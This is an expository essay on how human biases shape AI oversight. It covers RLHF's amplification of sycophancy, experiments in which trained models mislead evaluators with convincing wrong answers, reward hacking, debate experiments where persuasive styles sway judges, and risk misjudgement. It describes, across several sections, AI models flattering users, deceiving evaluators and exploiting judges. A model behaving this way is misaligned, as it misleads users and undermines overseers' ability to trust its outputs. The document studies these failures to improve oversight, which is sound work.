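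This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and comparing chatbots' answers may be much less distressing. The most direct test would be to check whether raters come to prefer comforting answers as they see more distressing material, but only companies and their contractors have the records needed. Outsiders can examine how finished models respond to people in distress, but a model that comforts people too readily might have learned this from strained raters, or its developers might have wanted a warm product.

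### How training amplifies a shared bias

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference in their quality. A bias can be added as a further term:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + b(f_A − f_B))

Here *r* is an answer's real quality, *f* measures some other feature, such as flattery, and *b* is how strongly that feature sways raters beyond its contribution to quality. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

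The reward model learns only from the choices. It can reproduce them exactly by giving each answer the score r̂ = r + bf, so the bias becomes part of the score. More comparisons of the same kind would not separate *r* from *bf*, because any two values with the same sum predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity between a person's values and biases.

Adding raters does reduce random error. If *N* independent raters compare the same two answers and a proportion *p* of them can be expected to choose A, the estimated difference in score is approximately

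(r_A − r_B) + b(f_A − f_B) ± 1/√(Np(1 − p))

The last term is the typical random error. With a hundred times as many raters, it is a tenth as large. The term with *b* does not contain *N*, so it stays the same.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A plain answer points out the flaw and has r = 1 and f = 0. A flattering answer praises the plan and mentions the flaw only in passing, so it has r = 0.5 and f = 1. Let b = 0.8. The chance that a rater prefers the flattering answer is σ(0.5 − 1 + 0.8) = σ(0.3), or 57%. With 100 raters, the random error in this percentage is about 5 points, so the plain answer might win by luck. With 10,000 raters, the error is half a point, and the developer can be almost certain that raters prefer the worse answer.

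The bias has this effect because the raters share it. If half of them had b = 0.8 and the other half disliked flattery just as strongly, with b = −0.8, only 39% of ratings would favour the flattering answer. The reward model would then score the plain answer 0.43 higher, close to the true difference of 0.5.

When the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, there is normally a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour, partly because the scores become unreliable for answers unlike those the raters saw. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with probability

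π ∝ π₀ exp(r̂/β)

where π₀ is the probability that the original model would give that answer and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β means that training pushes harder towards high scores. This is the opposite of β in the noisy-choice formula, where a larger number meant that choices followed the reward more closely.

In the example, the reward model scores the plain answer at 1 and the flattering one at 1.3. If the original model gives each answer half the time, training has these results:

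| Penalty β | Flattering answer, with the bias | Flattering answer, without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | less than 0.01% |

At β = 1, the model flatters as often as raters prefer flattery. At β = 0.1, it flatters 95% of the time, even though only 57% of raters would prefer the flattering answer. A low β also amplifies good judgements. Without the bias, 62% of raters would choose the plain answer, and a model trained at β = 0.1 would give it more than 99% of the time. RLHF can therefore produce a model that behaves more reliably than its raters judge, as long as their errors are mostly random.

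The result also depends on the size of the bias and on the original model. With b = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the model ends up flattering 27% of the time, much more than without the bias but less than the 50% it started with. If b = 0.8 but the original model flatters only once in a thousand answers, training raises the rate to only about 2%. Even the small shift in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example could matter. Moving raters from an even split to 53% in favour of a comforting answer changes the score difference by 0.12, which at β = 0.1 is enough to make the model give that answer 77% of the time.

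Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for any number of possible answers. Let *g* be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not. Training changes the frequency of the behaviour by

Cov(g, exp(r̂/β)) / E[exp(r̂/β)]

where E is the average over the original model's answers. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger values of exp(r̂/β). The behaviour becomes more common if the covariance is positive and less common if it is negative.

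Training can make a behaviour less common even when raters favour it in most comparisons. Suppose raters compare ten equally common pairs of answers. They choose the flattering answer 60% of the time in nine of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where flattery would be dangerous. Their strong dislike in the tenth pair slightly outweighs their mild liking in the others, so gentle training makes flattery less common. Harder training could make it more common if a few flattering answers have exceptionally high scores. The theory assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

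### Where sycophancy comes from

Flattery is one form of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. Their analysis of human preference data also provides direct evidence that *b* is positive, because raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

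Shapira and colleagues tested the next step with questions in which the user suggests or insists on a false answer. They had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The researchers then generated several new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher on average, and correction became more common on the others. Both changes were in the direction the theory predicts.

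OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite it as a case where the developer blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term preferences. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened other signals that limited sycophancy. Users in small trials had liked the new version, and the company released it although some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. The update changed several things at once, so the case is not a clean test of the ratings' effect. But it fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since people tend to favour answers that agree with them.

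Other evidence suggests that preference ratings are not the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models for which the developers had released a version from each stage of training. They used one test of whether a model drops a correct answer when the user argues, one of whether it adopts the user's opinions, and one of whether it is too eager to validate people who ask for personal advice. Averaged over the three models, the rates of sycophancy were:

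| Test | After pretraining | After training on worked examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Adopts the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Validates the user too readily | 47% | 78% | 79% |

The large increases in sycophancy came from training on the worked examples. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with the user's opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a later stage, which rewarded answers a program could verify.

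These results count against the claim that RLHF creates sycophancy from nothing, but they are weaker evidence about human raters than they seem. The models are small, and their developers used methods that learn from comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Developers of open models also often have other AI models label the comparisons. Human preferences can also enter through the worked examples, since people choose or write some of them and chatbots that earlier underwent RLHF write others. Yang and colleagues mainly blame developers' choice of training data rather than raters' preferences.

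Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help explain why studies of this question disagree. They tested thirteen versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and measured separately how firmly each model favoured its own answer and how far a user's suggestion moved it. If a suggestion moves two models equally, the less sure one may change its answer while the other keeps it, so counting changed answers can make the surer model look less easily influenced than it is.

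They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The first was leaning towards a claim about the answer that appeared in the prompt. Even models fresh from pretraining did this, and they leaned further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They could have learned this from human writing, and it is often sensible. The second was giving up an answer because the user objected. Pretrained models largely kept their answers when someone just asked whether they were sure and said that the answer seemed wrong, but every version with further training gave way more often. When the objection named another option, most of the further-trained models abandoned answers they had strongly favoured nearly as often as ones they had weakly favoured.

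In Yang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, pretrained models were the most likely to abandon a correct answer. The simulated users in those tests became more forceful and offered reasons and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues used a plain objection. Pretrained models may be easier to mislead with an argument. In both studies, some of the change had already happened after training on worked examples, before any training on preference ratings. Human ratings can therefore strengthen sycophancy, as the mechanism predicts, but correcting the ratings would not remove all of it.

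### Errors that raters cannot see

A careful rater can learn to watch for flattery, but a wrong answer that looks right is harder to guard against. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's work before and after the model had this kind of training. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of such work had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to test it. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts.

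| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated ratings | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, but evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They worked at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs.

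Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented statistics and quotations more convincing. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running simple tests of their own. In one example, a wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The wrong program written for the same problem before training passed 58% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

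Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The programming result calls for some caution, partly because the training used simulated human ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few real ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. The rule agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other. Other reasons for caution are that the models were small by later standards and the time limits were tight.

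Not all of the evaluators' errors were cognitive biases. Someone with three minutes to check a claim against a passage of several thousand words has good reason to rely on whether the argument is coherent. On Lieder and Griffiths's account, that could be a sensible use of limited time. Relying on coherence becomes a systematic error because training changes the answers. A clear and consistent argument may be a fair sign of correctness at first, but it is a much weaker one after a model has learned to produce such arguments for wrong answers too.

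### What human feedback has improved

Early evidence suggests that RLHF usually improves models, whereas it should usually make them worse if shared bias dominated human ratings. Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on worked examples and then on comparisons, using about forty contractors. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was a hundredth of the size. On tasks where the answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. It gave about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on tests of social prejudice.

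Raters' preference for InstructGPT is weak evidence by itself, because the raters might share the biases of the people who trained it. The test of common misconceptions is stronger evidence, because its correct answers do not depend on what raters like. Some of the improvement came from the worked examples rather than the comparisons.

This mechanism helps explain how the same method can reduce one fault and worsen another. Most raters can see when an answer is abusive or ignores the request, so they choose the better answer and training reinforces a good judgement. Bias has more influence when the difference in quality is small or hard to see. Many developers now add other kinds of feedback, which also limits how far one shared error can shape a model. But programs can verify only some kinds of answer, such as sums, and can't confirm that a criticism of someone's business plan is fair.

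## Checking work that the judge could not have done

Suppose a language model answers difficult questions correctly 75% of the time, and a judge who knows little about the subject approves every answer. The judge is then also right 75% of the time, but catches none of the model's errors. To do better, the judge has to reject some answers, and will sometimes reject a correct one. If the model is right with probability *m*, and the judge accepts a share *a* of its correct answers and catches a share *c* of its wrong ones, then

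judge's accuracy = m·a + (1 − m)·c

A judge's review is more accurate than automatic approval only if c is greater than (1 − a)·m/(1 − m), where c is the share of the model's errors she catches, a is the share of correct answers she accepts, and m is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Suppose she wrongly rejects one correct answer in twenty. If the model is right 75% of the time, she breaks even by catching 15% of its errors. If it is right 95% of the time, she has to catch 95% of them. At 99%, she can't match automatic approval even if she catches every error. Automatic approval becomes harder to beat as models improve, but it never catches the errors that remain. One of those errors may matter more than a hundred needless second looks, so a judge's catch rate is worth knowing separately from her accuracy.

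Judges can also lack the knowledge they need. Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it, as with a completed sudoku, but judging whether a surgeon's advice was sound requires much of what the surgeon knows. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways for a weaker judge, such as a person, to supervise a more capable AI system.

Two biases make the judge's job harder. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias can lead the judge to believe an answer, and confirmation bias can then lead the judge to favour evidence for it. A judge who knows nothing else is sensible to lean towards the answer of a model that is usually right. This becomes a bias when the judge discounts evidence that this particular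 answer is wrong.

### Debate and the people who judge it

The best-known method of scalable oversight is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems, both trained only to win, argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of someone who asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The traveller may never have thought about passports, but can follow the exchange. If the first system is good at predicting which arguments will win, its failure to find a better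 argument is some evidence that none exists.

Debate depends on the hypothesis that, with real people judging, the best argument for a true answer beats the best argument for a false one. A biased judge who is willing to reconsider could do well, because one of the debaters always has a reason to point out the bias. A judge who accepts anything that supports her existing views will side with whichever debater tells her what she already believes. Irving and Askell therefore expect debate to improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of strength and worsen the verdicts of those below it. They call the threshold an intuition, and accept that it might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

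Only experiments can show which side of the threshold people fall on. Language models could not sustain a debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters. When they announced the paper, they said OpenAI was hiring social scientists for this work. They wanted tasks where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't, where the false answer is plausible, and where the judge can check at least some facts. The debaters also have to be good at lying, since otherwise the honest side might win only because its opponent lacked practice.

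The researchers' informal trials of debate show how much the details matter. In one game, two people argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the picture, and each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The judge chose the liar after misunderstanding the question, which the honest expert never noticed. Letting the judge ask questions fixed this in a second debate.

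### Judges who have seen the model's answer

In practice, a person checking an AI system often knows what the system has claimed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested what judges do in that position. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered, questioned a language model freely, then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right, and the researchers had picked the questions so that the model's own answer was correct for exactly three of each person's four. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, in effect a one-round debate.

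People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model was wrong. These figures imply that they accepted about 82% of its correct answers. By the formula above, they would have had to catch 54% of its errors to do as well as copying.

In 20 of those 72 catches the judge did little, because the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, the judge caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Looking for contradictions won't work against a model whose wrong answers are consistent, and Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more consistent.

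Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly raise overall accuracy, but it made people rely less on the model, and they did better when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it is the result in this study most favourable to debate.

The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then did about twenty minutes of research. Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up to check its answer. This group scored 73% and the others 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert, so the study was a weak test of guided research.

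More troublingly, people were surer of GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the later participants, who received an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who checks four statements and finds them all correct may feel that she has verified the conclusion, even though the mistake is in a fifth.

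Another possible explanation is that the questions were difficult, so the sources people found may have been misleading or unclear, and an unbiased reader might have gone wrong too. The best way to separate the two explanations would be to have a large group research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. Ten people did so, and they scored 73%. Two of them beat all 106 of the main participants, and two others scored below 60%. Seeing an answer that was right 75% of the time apparently added little to what people could find for themselves, but ten people are too few to establish this.

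In an earlier, more encouraging trial, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who consulted a model did better than either the model or people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues re-examined the data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This helps only while people know things that the model doesn't. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit in their review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better than the people at a task, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

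### Judges with beliefs of their own

Debate gives the judge two answers to compare without revealing which one the model would have chosen. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested it on 68 people with firm views about COVID-19, half of whom accepted the mainstream scientific view and half of whom were sceptical of it. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as claims about how well different masks work. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. The researchers compared 448 debate sessions with 448 sessions of *consultancy*, in which a single copy argues for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong.

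| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. It was clearly better than consultancy for people with mainstream views, largely because the consultant talked many of them out of correct answers. Their verdicts went from right to wrong in 23% of consultancy sessions but only 9% of debates. For the sceptics, debate's lead of 4.7 points over consultancy was not statistically significant.

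The two groups started with almost the same accuracy, so their general outlook had little effect on how well they judged these claims. The trial is therefore good evidence that debate can help people who hold strong views, but weaker evidence that it corrects the errors those views cause. People were overconfident after both methods, though less so after debate.

Consultancy is an easy method to beat, because the consultant was right only about half the time and a judge who always agreed with it would have done no better than chance. Based on the published breakdown, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. If it had been right 75% of the time and judges had agreed with it at the same rates, they would have scored 72%, slightly above the 70% they reached with debate. Judges might have behaved differently with a more reliable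 consultant, but the calculation shows how much the comparison depends on how often the consultant lies.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tied the disputed claims more closely to what people already believed. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, will probably misjudge a claim about how American policy treated them in the 1970s. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across several set-ups, and about half of the judges started with the wrong general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, making three short speeches each.

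Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a change that would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group's starting accuracy was oddly low, since every other group of individual judges began between 50% and 52%. Some of the 16-point rise may therefore be a return to normal after a low score that was due to chance. But people who read a debate before discussing it in a group also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%. That rise was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, though it makes the main result less likely to be a fluke.

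To see whether people had learned anything beyond the claim under debate, the researchers asked a separate group about a different claim on the same topic after the debate. This group scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original claim before the debate. Carro and colleagues describe this as the benefit transferring, but the test against guessing gave p = 1.0 after correction, and the 95% interval for the score runs from 49% to 67%. The result is compatible with both no transfer and a good deal of it. The two debate groups finished with almost equal scores, but this also does little to show whether the benefit transferred, because the interval for the difference between them extends at least 13 points in each direction.

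Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Unlike in the Linda problem, nobody could prove the answer to the others in the group. Majority voting looked better. When the researchers counted votes within groups, the share of correct group verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. But Irving and Askell had warned that voting also strengthens errors that most of the judges share.

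### The same evidence in a different style

A debater can also try to win through how it presents its case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate between AI systems about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The researchers gave these styles to the truthful side as often as to the false one, to separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

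Verdicts moved towards the side using such a style by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough for that side to win about 59% of otherwise even contests. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The evidence therefore supports a combined effect but does not show which styles work.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if the style persuaded at least one model and dissuaded none. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of style when someone has looked for arguments that sway a judge. This is reasonable, since training a debater to win is also a search for such arguments, but it overstates the effect of style in ordinary debates.

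Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but each of the four stories used only one order, so the truthful side may have had an easier case in the two where it went first. They also report that the 30% of judges who correctly named the manipulated side were less likely to vote for it. But judges were asked about manipulation after they gave their verdict, and people may be quicker to see manipulation in a case they have just rejected.

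### Why the results differ

The trials gave judges different amounts of new information. In some earlier experiments, the debaters could read and quote from a text the judge could not see. Debate worked well there, and non-expert judges in a study by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) reached 88% accuracy. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and gave the debaters no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. This would also explain some of their mixed results with AI judges, which often knew the answers already. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

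Facts help a judge only if they bear on the answer. In Liu's detective stories, the judges learned everything from the debaters, yet they were right only about half the time, because the same clues fitted either suspect. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Perhaps a judge should look for such evidence first, or perhaps some debates had more of it.

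The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Rahman and Carro compared judges with their own earlier answers and with a consultant that was often wrong. Recchia's judges had to beat a model that was right three times out of four. A developer deciding whether to pay for human review faces Recchia's comparison, because the alternative is to accept the model's answers as they are. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern model that argued for its own answer.

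The hardest difference to remove between experiments and real use may be whether judges know the model's answer. An experimenter can hide the answer, but a company that asks reviewers whether its model is honest about its own goals cannot, because the reviewers will guess what the model claims. If the model has been right about nearly everything else, they will probably start out believing it. Debate might still help them, but most of the evidence that it helps comes from judges who had no such reason to favour one side.

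### Debaters that learn to win

The AI systems in these trials followed instructions and had not been trained on the verdicts of the people judging them. In the original proposal, developers train debaters on the judge's verdicts, which makes whatever sways the judge more common. Truthful debaters won 57.6% of the time in Carro's main trial. If their opponents gained 8.6 points from a style that the truthful side did not use, truthful debaters would win 49% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks and may not combine like this. Still, the advantage of truth in one trial is about as large as the effect of style in the other, and much of debate's promise depends on how far the first exceeds the second.

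A truthful debater could learn the same style, and the advantage might then cancel out. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, but less accurate with stronger consultants, who argue without an opponent. Persuasive skill seems to have helped the truth more than falsehood when an opponent could respond, at least where the debaters could quote a text.

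The first results from training are mixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate, with a weaker AI as the judge. Compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback, debate reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. But accuracy levelled off below what a model can reach when a program verifies its answers. The researchers think that with current methods, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. Their judge was similar in design and training to the model it supervised, and they caution that people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

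The gap in ability between judge and system also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap. In all four, success became less likely as the system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) concludes that oversight will depend less on how closely the judge looks and more on rules that make honesty the better strategy. People still have to choose those rules and need a way to find out whether they work.

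Researchers could score the judges in all of these trials because the questions, whether about law, medicine or the identity of a culprit, had known answers. Whether an AI system's plan for a hospital serves patients well is partly a question of values, and it may have no known answer. Good performance on factual questions would be encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ for value judgements, and these trials did not test them.

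## Misjudging the danger, and whether bias is a reason for alignment research

Before any judge sees an AI system's answers, managers set a budget for testing it and legislators decide whether to require tests. Both base their decisions on how dangerous they think the system could be. When Yudkowsky brought psychology into the argument, he was mainly worried that people would misjudge this danger. If they systematically underestimate it, they will do too little safety work, however good their methods of oversight are.

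### From bias to too little safety work

Yudkowsky begins his chapter by saying that by far the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He blames anthropomorphism. People predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human minds are built alike. They predict machines the same way, without realizing that these predictions have no basis.

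He compares this to old magazine covers on which a giant insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found her attractive and never asked whether an insect would. The artist might reply that advanced aliens could re-engineer themselves to prefer soft skin. However, only a creature that already had human tastes would want to do that. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a clever enough machine would see the value of kindness and rewrite itself to be kind. A developer who believes this has no reason to fund research on making the machine kind.

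Yudkowsky also thinks that people underrate intelligence. They associate the word with the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, which is tiny compared with the gap between people and mice. So they imagine a superintelligent machine as a brilliant professor, who has less power than someone with a gun or a fortune. He expects researchers and donors who picture AI this way to neglect preparing for it and to miss its benefits, including its possible use against other global dangers.

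His chapter on biases adds several more general errors, including one that comes from *availability*, the mental shortcut in the letter R example. People overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, and Yudkowsky cites a study in which these errors closely followed newspaper coverage. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people may give it too little thought.

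*Scope neglect* is the tendency to respond to a problem in much the same way whatever its size. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In another study, when the risk from drinking water was 600 times greater, people would pay only four times as much to remove it. If people respond to AI risk in the same way, they may spend little more on preventing a disaster that could kill billions than on preventing one that could kill thousands.

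People also overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Seven events with a 90% chance each will all happen 48% of the time, while at least one of seven events with a 10% chance each will happen 52% of the time. Davies and Roy-Stang cite an experiment in which people consistently preferred to bet on all seven happening. Yudkowsky points out that humanity could die out in several ways, so people may underestimate the total risk. They may also find a plan more reassuring if it lists five safeguards. If all five have to work and each works 90% of the time, the plan succeeds only 59% of the time.

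Overconfidence makes these misjudgments worse. In one study, people judged which of two causes of death was more common. When they gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right, they were right only 73% of the time. A developer who is 99% sure that a system is safe might be similarly overconfident.

Enthusiasm may also lead people to underestimate risks. Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) found that telling people about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power lowered their estimates of its risks, although the information contained nothing about risk. Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected more good from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it.

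Finally, people look to each other to decide whether there is an emergency. In one experiment, 75% of people who were alone in a room reported smoke entering it, but only 10% did when two actors beside them ignored it. AI researchers may have had a further reason to stay quiet. Yudkowsky wrote that after the field's earlier failed promises, it took daring just to discuss human-level AI, and more to discuss precautions against smarter-than-human AI. That explanation is now out of date, since in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

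### Biases inside a development team

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger consider how a team could release a system that nobody can stop, either because the team underestimates the system's power or because it wrongly believes the system is aligned. In a 2018 draft of their research agenda, Critch listed biases that could cause these mistakes.

*Escalation of commitment* means investing more in a failing project because one has already invested a lot. Management researchers have found it in software projects. A team whose system is powerful but hard to align might keep patching it instead of starting again with a safer design. *Illusion of control* means overestimating one's influence over events. In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer, people who chose their own lottery ticket wanted about four times as much money to give it up as people who were handed one. The *mere-exposure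 effect* is the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, so developers might come to feel that a familiar model is safe.

These three suggestions vary in strength. Escalation in software projects is fairly close to the situation Critch describes. The evidence for mere exposure is further from it, because most of the experiments used things like nonsense words, shapes and photographs of strangers. A team that works with a model for months also learns its faults, which a shape doesn't have.

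Davies and Roy-Stang extend Yudkowsky's list to policymakers and safety researchers. A policymaker might think it more likely that one particular company will build human-level AI than that anyone will, and so write rules only for that company. A run of successful products could also hide a small chance of disaster. Yudkowsky describes an investment with a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. It loses about $10 on average, but it may look steadily profitable for months.

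Davies and Roy-Stang also discuss *restraint bias*, in which people overestimate their self-control. In one experiment, smokers with an inflated view of their willpower exposed themselves to more temptation and smoked more. Someone who uses a chatbot at work may sincerely intend to check every fact in its answers, then skip the checks when they become tedious. A safety plan that depends on such checks would be less reliable than it looks. They found no proven remedy for the bias.

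Davies and Roy-Stang's claims are mostly extrapolation. They chose biases that seemed relevant to AI and reasoned about their likely effects. They propose many experiments to test these predictions but did not run them.

| Bias | Possible effect on judgements about AI | Where the main evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Expecting human motives and limits | Stories about an imaginary computer |
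| Availability | Ignoring disasters that have never happened | Causes of death, floods |
| Scope neglect | Caring little more about a far larger disaster | Birds, lakes, drinking water |
| Enthusiasm lowers perceived risk | Assuming that useful systems are safe | Nuclear power, unfamiliar shares |
| Errors about combined probabilities | Trusting long chains of safeguards | Bets on dice and marbles |
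| Overconfidence | Being too sure that a system is safe | General knowledge, engineering, medicine |
| Escalation of commitment | Keeping an unsafe design | Business and software projects |
| Illusion of control | Overrating one's power to correct a system | Lotteries and other games of chance |
| Mere exposure | Trusting a familiar system | Words, shapes and faces |

Yudkowsky acknowledged that he relied on general psychology because nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about existential risks, and he wrote that somebody should.

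### How people judge AI when someone measures it

Only the first entry in the table rests mainly on judgements about AI, and the computer in Barrett and Keil's study was fictional. People who read stories about it pictured it as human less often than people who read the same stories about God pictured God as human. Readers may also have simplified the stories to make them easier to retell. Expecting humanlike behaviour from language models is less clearly a mistake, because they learned from human writing.

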